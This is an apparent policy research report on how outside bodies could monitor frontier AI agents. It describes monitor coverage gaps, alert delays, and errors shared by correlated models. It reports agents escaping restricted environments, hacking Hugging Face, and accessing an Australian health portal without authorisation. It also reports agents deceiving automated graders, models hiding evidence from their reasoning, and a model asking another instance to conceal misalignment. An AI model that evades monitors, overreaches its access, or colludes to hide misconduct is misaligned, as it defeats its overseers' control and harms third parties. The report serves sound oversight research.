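The reviewing model gets the same context the agent had when it acted. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, it checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier material to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

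OpenAI's system in March 2026 was much simpler. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed internal coding agents only after their sessions had ended. A regulator could have matched that timing if it had received transcripts every night. To match the October system, it would need a feed that ran all day, but it still wouldn't need control over OpenAI's computers.

The investigative agent would be harder to copy, because it can look up the purpose of an evaluation. An agent that tries to break into a computer is doing what it should during a hacking test, and a monitor that didn't know about the test would flag every run. The developer would have to share its test descriptions, which it may want to keep secret so that future models don't learn the tests in training. OpenAI also uses one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that may require someone to step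 in, and another to look for behaviour that researchers should study. A regulator might want both, but only the security investigator needs a fast feed.

Even when a monitor has access to the evidence, the choice of model matters. In OpenAI's tests, which used recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on its sister models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI concedes that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitor's instruction for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company doesn't publish the catch rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the remaining difference is.

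### Counting the runs that never arrive

OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also says it monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. METR and Redwood estimated coverage at 75% to 94% for part of OpenAI's traffic, but they did so before the company expanded the system.

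The share of traffic eligible for monitoring can also overstate the share that is actually reviewed. METR and Redwood found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible, as one news outlet reported, the monitor may have reviewed only about 89% of the total. One of the fixes that OpenAI had reported as complete was still in progress at the end of October, and METR corrected its summary.

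An outsider can't tell from the transcripts it receives whether any are missing. It needs a count of runs from a separate source, such as the system that assigns computing power to agents. If that system lists a million runs and the outsider has 900,000 transcripts, it knows to ask for the other 100,000. A list of only run numbers and times would reveal little beyond how heavily the developer uses its agents, so the developer would have a weak case for withholding it.

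The developer also has to share transcripts of real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports on models that often reason about what an evaluation is testing. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models with better test results still tended to do better in production. An outsider with only test transcripts could therefore roughly compare two agents, but might set the wrong threshold for everyday work.

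### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off during the evaluations that led to the July break-in, but security tools that tracked activity on its computers raised alerts well beforehand. According to its incident report, OpenAI had monitored reasoning mainly in internal coding, and less in research.

On 27 June, a tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, another alert led responders to a shared software service that agents had compromised. The responders took the service offline, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's next relevant alert came on 19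 July, and on 20 July the company connected its own agents to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats the week it took OpenAI to learn of the breach as one of the report's main findings.

The logs contained warnings, but the people who received them didn't understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. In its report on the incident (2026), METR counts over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. A monitor reading the transcripts could have explained the odd network activity to the staff investigating it.

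That monitor might not have needed to be very capable. OpenAI found that the agents' reasoning was highly explicit when they tried to deceive the automated graders, so an open-weight model several months behind the frontier could plausibly have noticed these attempts. In July, the lack of any misalignment monitor on those evaluations probably mattered much more than the strength of the monitors OpenAI had elsewhere.

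OpenAI's replay of the incident fits this reading, since it produced an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI says it believes the alert would have given staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

This is the company's own reconstruction, and it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what had happened and spending weeks studying the same agents' behaviour. The replay also can't show that anyone would have acted on the alert, and the staff who saw the alert in June let the evaluation continue. Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR, but says that confirming the claims in OpenAI's August report, including an earlier version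 of this one, was outside the scope of its work.

A regulator could run a more useful version of this test by asking for the July transcripts, mixing them with innocent runs from similar evaluations, and giving them all to the open-weight model it was considering as a monitor. It would have to write the monitor's instruction without tailoring it to the July events. If the model flagged the escape but few of the innocent runs, the regulator would have direct evidence that an outsider's monitor could have caught a serious incident.

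An early alert also needs someone to read it. Diario TI reports that because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for alerts from frontier training. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. The July incident arose in evaluations, and the breach began on Saturday, 11 July. A similar alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday and first read at 9 a.m. on Monday would go unread for 63 hours, more than twice the 30-hour head start in the replay.

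OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. This would help, but any false alarm not dismissed in time would halt someone's work. The false-alarm rate therefore limits how quickly a developer can respond, and it also adds to the number of cases reviewers must read. A weak outside monitor with many false alarms would be a poor choice for triggering pauses.

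### Fifteen minutes to flag, hours to stop

The September breach is better evidence than the replay, because the monitoring system was running at the time. On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to identify the author of a blog post reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been closed. The system flagged this after about 15 minutes, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

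The monitor accounted for roughly a tenth of that delay, so one that flagged the breach immediately would have saved only about 15 minutes. In response, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening and added two independent controls, either of which should be enough to block that kind of access. Training of its most advanced models stopped for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune.

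The monitoring was less reliable than this one case suggests. OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and its system had underrated the severity of some of these cases. Some alerts were misread because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, which made it seem that it hadn't left the closed environment. A stronger monitor might have avoided the mistake, but checking the network logs would have been more reliable, because they would show whether a request had left that environment.

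Slow detection can also leave victims uninformed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. If a regulator had received alerts directly, OpenAI could not have waited a month to disclose the breach, but those alerts would have required someone to run a monitor on that agent.

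In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework, with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. The reports help a regulator learn what to look for, but they cover only cases the company found, so they can't show how many it missed.

### If reasoning traces become less informative

An outside monitor that reads only transcripts depends heavily on the agent's reasoning, which may be getting less reliable as evidence. Models did badly when OpenAI first tested whether they could control their reasoning traces. According to Diario TI, the company now says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. The article gives no measurement, so the change may be small. A model that can control its reasoning also won't necessarily use that control to hide anything.

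Any decline in how openly agents state their plans would hurt a weak monitor most. If an agent writes that it is about to copy the answers, almost any model can recognise the problem. Without that sentence, the monitor has to work out what happened from perhaps hundreds of commands, which takes skill closer to the agent's own. A developer with a stronger monitor, full logs and activation probes has more ways to find out than an outsider with a modest model and a set of transcripts.

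Training can make misconduct harder to detect. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to keep misbehaving but leave the evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI has seen this happen. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training run sets off a misalignment monitor, and keeps the run in the training data. The monitor runs alongside training, so training doesn't have to wait for its results. The drawback of this policy is that the agent sometimes gets its full reward for a run in which it misbehaved. OpenAI plans to discourage misbehaviour during training by other means, including separate models that reward aligned behaviour. An outsider would want to know what those models are allowed to read.

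A developer can also break such a policy by accident. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by staff at Redwood Research, responds to an OpenAI study of training in which the company had graded reasoning traces by mistake. The reviewers worry about companies that cannot reliably prevent such errors before they affect several frontier models. One reader suggested partnering more with independent auditors before a model's release.

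An outside body needs some facts about training as well as transcripts. It should know whether any part of the reward depended on the agent's reasoning or on a monitor's score, and the developer could disclose this without revealing the rest of its training method. OpenAI already tracks how often its monitors raise flags at each stage of reinforcement learning. If the outside body saw those counts drop suddenly, it would want to know whether the agent had started behaving better or had learned to describe its behaviour differently.

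The outsider could also measure how much the reasoning traces help by running its monitor twice on the same transcripts of known misbehaviour for each new agent, once with the reasoning and once without. Suppose the monitor catches 75% of the misbehaviour with the reasoning and 50% without it for one agent, then 60% and 50% for the next. The benefit of the reasoning has shrunk from 25 points to 10, although the monitor's ability to judge actions hasn't changed. A regulator could agree with the developer in advance that a drop this large would entitle it to more evidence, such as network logs or scores from activation probes.

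## Could an outside body use a frontier developer's model as its monitor?

An outside body could probably use a frontier developer's model as its monitor. For monitoring a company's internal agents, the best place to run the model would be on the company's own premises. The outside body could also access the developer's model through an API, use a rival developer's model, or have a government hold frontier weights in a secure facility. Each of these arrangements has a precedent in testing or other government work, but nobody appears to have used one to monitor a developer's agents continuously.

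| Arrangement | Capability | Who could alter or withdraw the model | Who would see the transcripts | Time to replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model through an API | Up to the agent's own level | The developer | The developer and the outsider | Weeks |
| Rival's model through an API | Close to the agent's level | The rival | The rival as well | Weeks |
| Frontier weights in a government facility | Close at first, then falling behind | The government, though the developer could refuse to supply updates | The government | Perhaps months |
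| Model run by outsiders on the developer's premises | Up to the agent's own level | The developer, though outsiders might notice | The developer and the outsiders on site | Days to weeks |

The replacement times are rough judgements, and they depend mostly on how long the outsider takes to test a new version.

Borrowing a frontier model removes the open-weight lag, but the monitor still falls behind the agent during vetting and service. Suppose the borrowed model starts level with the agent, vetting takes three months, and time horizons double every four months. The agent's time horizon would be 1.7 times the monitor's on the monitor's first day in service and 4.8 times after six months. With an open-weight monitor, the ratios would be 3.4 and 9.5. But if a regulator vetted open-weight models in one month and replaced them every three months, the ratio would peak at 4, slightly below the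 borrowed model's ratio after six months.

### The developer's model through an API

In this arrangement, the outsider writes the monitor's instruction, submits transcripts, receives suspicion scores and sets the threshold. The developer supplies the model and the computers. If the transcripts come from the developer's own agents, no other company needs to see them. The outsider gives up some secrecy, though, because the developer could read the instruction and learn what the monitor is looking for.

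METR had a similar problem in its January 2026 study, because it could not get agents' visible reasoning through an API with zero data retention, a setting under which the company keeps no copy of what a user sends. For runs that included this reasoning, METR therefore used only main tasks that were already public, which left it with fewer. A regulator with a secret collection of test transcripts would have to either accept that the developer might keep copies or negotiate better terms.

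An API can give an outsider a lot of access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. But the contract gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review led to no changes in its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

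A regulator's monitor would need stronger terms, because an alert is of little use if the regulator needs the company's permission to act on it or disclose it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with assessors. These terms classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an assessor produces using those models, and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. If a regulator used an unreleased OpenAI model as its monitor on the same terms, the monitor's alerts would be OpenAI's confidential information.

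OpenAI also says it gives assessors models intended for the public or ready for production by default, and provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. An outsider with default access might therefore use a released model to monitor a more capable, unreleased agent.

The developer could also change the model behind the API without telling anyone. An outsider could check for this by keeping 200 transcripts of known misbehaviour and resubmitting them from time to time. If the monitor normally catches 80%, it should flag about 160 of them. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 11, so a fall to 140 would strongly suggest something had changed. The outsider would need to mix these transcripts with ordinary ones and replace them regularly, so the developer couldn't easily recognise the test.

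Safety filters could also stop a monitor from returning a score. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of their own models' filters, which would have interfered with the tests. A monitor reading the transcript of a cyber attack might trigger similar filters. If it returns no score, the outsider should send the run to a person for review, since treating it as innocent would leave some of the most serious cases unread.

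### A rival developer's model

A rival developer's model would be about as capable as the agent, and the monitored company could not alter it. But using it would send that company's internal transcripts through a competitor's computers.

At OpenAI's request, METR's monitorability study used only OpenAI models to read the transcripts that contained GPT-5's visible reasoning. The tasks were METR's own and involved no OpenAI research, so OpenAI was presumably protecting the reasoning itself. The request also excluded open-weight monitors, even though an evaluator can run those on its own machines. If OpenAI imposed the same condition on a regulator, the regulator could choose only among OpenAI's models.

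The closest precedent for using a rival's model is an exercise from the summer of 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models for flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight.

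Anthropic's half looked somewhat like monitoring. An agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The transcripts did not identify the model being scored, except in rare cases where the model named itself. So one developer's model can read and score long transcripts from another's. Bowman and colleagues caution that automated scoring of such long and unusual conversations is not completely reliable, although they found it most consistently reasonable for serious misuse. OpenAI also found that its automated grader made mistakes. In one test of resistance to attacks, the Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI had allowed for those mistakes.

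The exercise was still far from continuous monitoring. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, in invented situations, on models that customers could already use. Neither company read the other's records of real work or examined its internal agents. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that depended on the models' private reasoning, and it couldn't test o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model's API. By the time the results appeared on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which the exercise didn't cover.

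A rival can also withdraw its model. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic says it has also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that supplies a monitor may therefore have commercial or political reasons to stop. A regulator would need a long notice period in its contract and a second model it had already tested.

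### Frontier weights in a government facility

A government could avoid both the leak to a rival and the risk of sudden withdrawal by holding the monitor's weights in its own facility. The monitored developer would send its transcripts there, and the company that supplied the monitor would never see them.

Governments already use frontier models in a similar way. Anthropic says it has deployed its models on the US government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. In April 2026, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not control these models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch". Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that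 Anthropic said in the same filing that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks.

Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because the government was accusing it of having too much influence over military systems. If the claim is accurate, a regulator with the same arrangement would not have to worry about the supplier switching off the monitor, but the supplier could still refuse to provide the next version.

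Replacing the model could also take a long time. ASIS International reported that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked as expected. A monitor with one job should be easier to replace than a model that the military uses for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. But even half that delay would be long enough for time horizons that double every four months to grow by 30%.

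A civilian regulator also couldn't be expected to match the Pentagon's resources and security. A body such as the European AI Office would have to protect model weights worth billions to their owner and the transcripts of every company it monitored, and a single break-in could expose both.

### A model on the developer's premises

Outsiders could instead run the monitor inside the company, where the transcripts are, using either the company's newest model or one they bring. They would write the monitor's instruction, set the threshold and keep the alert records.

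METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which includes access to internal systems and the right to publish findings, provides much of what an outside body would need to use a developer's model as its monitor. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

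That arrangement gives people access, whereas a monitor would be software running all day. In one respect a developer should find the software easier to accept, because secrets can't leak to a competitor through a model that never leaves the developer's premises. The outsiders would still have to read the flagged runs, but those are a small share of all runs.

Running the model on site could also close the gap between released and unreleased models, because outsiders could install a new version when the developer starts using it internally, before customers or a government facility receive it. They would still have to vet it.

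The weakness is that the developer controls the building and the power supply, and perhaps the machine as well. Outsiders could compute a checksum of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but a machine under the developer's control could report a false one. They would therefore want their own hardware, or at least the same hidden test transcripts they would use with an API. Neither would help if the developer ended the arrangement, which it could do under a voluntary agreement, so a regulator would need a legal right to remain.

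On balance, this option looks best for internal agents, because it offers the newest models without sending confidential transcripts elsewhere. A government facility offers better protection against having the model withdrawn and might serve as a backup. A rival's model makes most sense in one of these two settings, where the rival cannot see the transcripts.

### Would a related monitor share the agent's blind spots?

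Two of the four arrangements would probably use a model from the same developer as the agent, perhaps the same model. The main objection is that such a monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent mistakes an important folder for an unimportant one and deletes it, a monitor that makes the same mistake won't flag the deletion.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

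A shared developer explains only part of this. In that set of models, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 13 to 14 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a second set, of 349 models, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and higher accuracy about 5. So related models share more errors, but choosing a monitor from another company may not help much if both models are very capable.

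More recent results for frontier models are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their mistakes were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. The average correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, it was 0.56. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the overall figure for frontier models on this test.

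Different models also make correlated errors on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

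A regulator might therefore prefer a monitor that is less like frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight ones. But the open-weight models were right 66% of the time, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged 92%.

A short calculation shows what a regulator would gain and lose. Let *a* be how often the agent's model is wrong, *m* how often the monitor is wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. When the agent's model is wrong, the chance that the monitor is wrong too is

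*m* + ρ√(*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *a*) / *a*)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the chance is *m*. If an agent's model is wrong 8% of the time, a rival frontier model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would repeat about 60% of its mistakes. An open-weight model with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.07 would repeat about 45%. So the weaker model would catch more of the agent's mistakes, about 55% compared with 40%.

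But the weaker, open-weight model would also be wrong on about 33% of the items that the agent's model got right, compared with about 4% for the rival. In monitoring, many of those extra errors would be false alarms. The weaker model's advantage on shared mistakes would also nearly disappear at the lower correlation of 0.42, because the rival would then repeat only about 47% of the agent's model's mistakes.

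These figures don't apply directly to agents. Choosing the better of two answers is much simpler than reading a long transcript, and the open-weight models in the study had at most about nine billion parameters. A regulator would use a much stronger model, which would make fewer mistakes but might share more of them with frontier models. The advantage of frontier models also varies by task. On a set of answers built for safety research, the three frontier models averaged 71% and the open-weight models 65%.

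The calculation still supports the reply to the objection. An unrelated monitor is useful only if it is also capable enough to understand what the agent is doing. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model scored more accurate models too low, because it gave no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A weak monitor might similarly raise an alarm about a capable agent's sensible action because it did not understand the action.

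### Does a model go easy on its own work?

A monitor might detect a mistake and still judge it too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the true figures were 41% and 51%.

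This result is a reason for caution about using a monitor from the agent's own model family. Some of the effect probably comes from shared mistakes, since a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. However, Goel and colleagues used models that are now old, and marking exam answers rarely requires a model to look for harm.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to agent monitoring. In its experiments, models wrote software patches and then rated them. In one setting, the model received the patch in a new conversation, as if a user had submitted it. In the others, it rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it.

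The score for the ratings is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.99 when they rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating came in the turn after the patch, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction if it had written the patch earlier in the same conversation.

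The bias arose when the patch appeared on the model's own side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues say these failures are relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript into a new context.

That helps an outsider that borrows the agent's own model, because it would naturally submit transcripts in a new conversation. The outsider should forbid the developer from saving money by asking the agent to review itself at the end of a task. It should also test the monitor on work by the agent that the monitor will oversee. The bias often disappeared when other models wrote the patches, so a test on those could make the monitor look better than it is.

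The experiment used short tasks, and a new conversation might not help if a model deliberately protected copies of itself. There is some reason to worry about this, since METR reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's monitors work best when based on Sol, so its best monitor could be a copy of the model that made these attempts. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, but a regulator would have good reason not to rely on Sol alone to monitor itself.

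### Requiring a different model

One proposed remedy is for legal instruments to require a monitor built on a different model from the agent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that could support such rules. A registry would tie each AI system to an identified legal person, and software would check each of the system's actions against the terms set for it in a "smart legal instrument".

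Such a rule would prevent the simplest form of favouritism, a model judging its own work. It would also be easier to enforce than a general duty to use an independent monitor, because an inspector could compare the names and versions of the two models.

Two models can have different names and still be nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A rule requiring the monitor and the agent to come from different companies would have accepted this pair. It might also have rejected two models from one company that made quite different mistakes.

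A developer could also comply by choosing a monitor that differed from the agent's model because it was weak, so the rule would need to set a minimum catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, measured on the agent's transcripts. The regulator could then choose, from the models that met this standard, the one that caught the most cases that the agent's own model missed. The developer would have to let the regulator run the agent's model on the same transcripts, either through an API or on the developer's premises.

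## How could a weak trusted monitor be combined with a developer's strong one?

An outside body could combine a weak trusted monitor with a developer's strong one in four ways. The weak monitor could read everything the strong one reads, recheck a sample of the runs the strong one cleared, or check evidence that the strong one gives for its verdicts. Or the outside body could leave the reading to the strong monitor and use planted test cases to measure how often it fails.

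For now, it would probably work best for the developer's strong monitor to do most of the reading and for the outside body to test it with cases the developer hadn't seen. The weak monitor would read the most dangerous kinds of run in full, in case the strong one failed. Checkable evidence could eventually let a weak monitor do much more, but so far it has helped only some pairs of models, mostly on puzzles, code and mathematics.

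### Both monitors read everything

The developer sends every transcript to both monitors, and a run goes to review if either one flags it. The weak monitor must be able to follow a whole transcript and recognise some misbehaviour without help. The developer can set the threshold for its own monitor, but the outside body has to set the weak monitor's, because a developer tired of false alarms could otherwise raise that threshold until they stopped.

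Suppose the strong monitor has a catch rate of 90% and the weak one 50%. Together they catch

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*

where *c* is the strong monitor's catch rate and *r* is the share of its misses that the weak monitor catches. If the two monitors' misses are independent, *r* is 50% and the pair catches 95%. If the weak monitor catches nothing that the strong one misses, *r* is zero and the pair catches 90%, no more than the strong monitor alone. The true figure is probably in between, since different models often make the same mistakes. If the strong monitor fails altogether, the pair catches 50%.

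The weak monitor adds many more false alarms than catches. If the strong monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, the weak one wrongly flags 5%, and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. In 100,000 runs of which 10 are bad, the strong monitor alone would catch nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the monitors' misses are also independent, the weak one would add an average of half a catch and about 4,950 false alarms, which would take 825 hours to review at ten minutes each. A developer whose strong monitor was working would probably catch more by lowering that monitor's threshold and using those hours to review the extra alarms it raised.

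The weak monitor is useful mainly as insurance against the strong one failing. If there is a one in ten chance that the strong monitor has failed altogether, perhaps because of a bad update or because it is deliberately protecting the agent, its expected catch rate is 81%. Adding the weak monitor raises the expected catch rate to between 86% and 90.5%.

Adding more weak monitors would help less than one might expect from their number. Kohli calculates that his panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and Hossain and colleagues estimate about 3.5 for their ten open-weight judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models at marking answers right or wrong, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. No group of small judges did as well by debating as its strongest member had done alone.

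The two monitors can also fail together if they both read a transcript that is wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research found unreliable records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A weak monitor that reads other evidence may therefore be more useful than one that reads the same transcript.

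In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested this idea on payments. Twelve small open-weight monitors from four model families each checked a proposed payment against one of three records, such as the invoice or the company's list of suppliers. When false evidence reliably led monitors to approve a fraud, it misled only those that had read the same record. Three closed frontier models showed the same pattern, so greater capability did not remove the problem.

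Zanolini then compared two rules for approving a payment. One counted the monitors' votes, and the other required approval from monitors that had read at least two different records. The rules were equally safe on new data, but counting votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while the two-record rule blocked 0.9%. No rule based on the twelve monitors alone withstood every attack in the study, so Zanolini fixed this by adding a conventional program that compared the records field by field.

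An agent's research is harder to check against independent records than a payment is. But a weak monitor, or even a simple program, could check the network logs for outgoing connections that the agent's task didn't allow.

The number of people available to read alerts limits how much traffic the weak monitor can cover. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's reporting that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A weak monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 2.5 to 5 million of these. To add only 50 to 100 false alarms a week, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and at that rate it would probably catch only the most blatant misbehaviour.

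The outside body could instead use the weak monitor only on the runs that could do the most damage, such as those with access to training code or to the monitoring system. If there were 10,000 of these a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms. Researchers have also had a weak model pick out excerpts for a stronger one to judge. This caught more than the weak model did alone, but an outside body that did this would again depend on the stronger model.

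### The weak monitor rechecks a sample

A cheaper arrangement is for the strong monitor to read every run and the weak one to reread a random sample of those the strong one cleared. The developer records the strong monitor's verdict on every run, then sends the outside body a list of run numbers, each with a checksum of the transcript. The outside body draws the sample, and the developer hands over those transcripts. If the developer edited a transcript after learning that it was in the sample, the checksum would no longer match.

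The outside body sets the weak monitor's threshold and the sample size. The weak monitor has to recognise misbehaviour that a stronger model let through. This is difficult if the strong monitor missed the misbehaviour because it was subtle. It may be easy if the strong monitor was broken or deliberately ignored it.

With a 5% sample, the weak monitor rereads one in twenty of the bad runs that the strong monitor missed and catches at most about half of those, so the overall catch rate rises from 90% to at most about 90.25%. The table compares the designs on the same 100,000 runs, 10 of which are bad.

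| Arrangement | Bad runs caught if misses are independent | Bad runs caught if the strong monitor fails altogether | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor alone | 9 | 0 | About 1,000 |
| Both read everything | 9.5 | 5 | About 5,950 |
| Weak monitor rechecks 5% of cleared runs | 9.03 | 0.25 | About 1,250 |

Sampling removes most of the extra false alarms, but also almost all of the protection against the strong monitor failing. If the strong monitor failed altogether, the weak one would have only a 22% chance of flagging at least one of the 10 bad runs. After a million runs with 100 bad ones, that chance would be 92%. So a sample can reveal a broken monitor, but perhaps only after dozens of bad runs have been missed.

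The outside body could include more of the strong monitor's misses in its sample by choosing risky runs more often. Suppose runs with network access make up 10% of the total and contain 80% of the misses. A sample of 5% of all runs, drawn entirely from this group, would cover half the group and include about 40% of the misses, compared with about 5% if the sample were drawn at random from all runs. But the outside body would then miss any misbehaviour in other runs, so it should still draw part of its sample from all runs.

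### The strong monitor shows its evidence

The strong monitor could instead be required to support each verdict with evidence that the weak one can check. To flag a run, it might quote a command and the instruction that the command broke. The weak monitor would confirm that both quotations were in the transcript and that they conflicted. It would only need to be able to check a specific claim, not find the problem on its own.

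Clearing a run is harder, because the strong monitor has to show that nothing went wrong. It might list every file the agent changed and every outgoing connection, and cite the instruction that permitted each one. A program could check the list against the system logs, and the weak monitor could judge whether the cited instructions gave permission. A person would review any run without adequate evidence. The outside body decides what counts as adequate, which has the same effect as setting a threshold.

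The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A sound proof system limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a low average error on a set of tasks. The distinction matters to a regulator because a strong monitor protecting an agent could use whichever argument the weak monitor was worst at judging. Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a language model may not do.

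Debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, applies a similar idea to AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge could in principle certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though it may take a very long time. But the result describes ideal debaters and does not show how to train them. The paper argues that research on overseeing stronger models should concentrate on learning.

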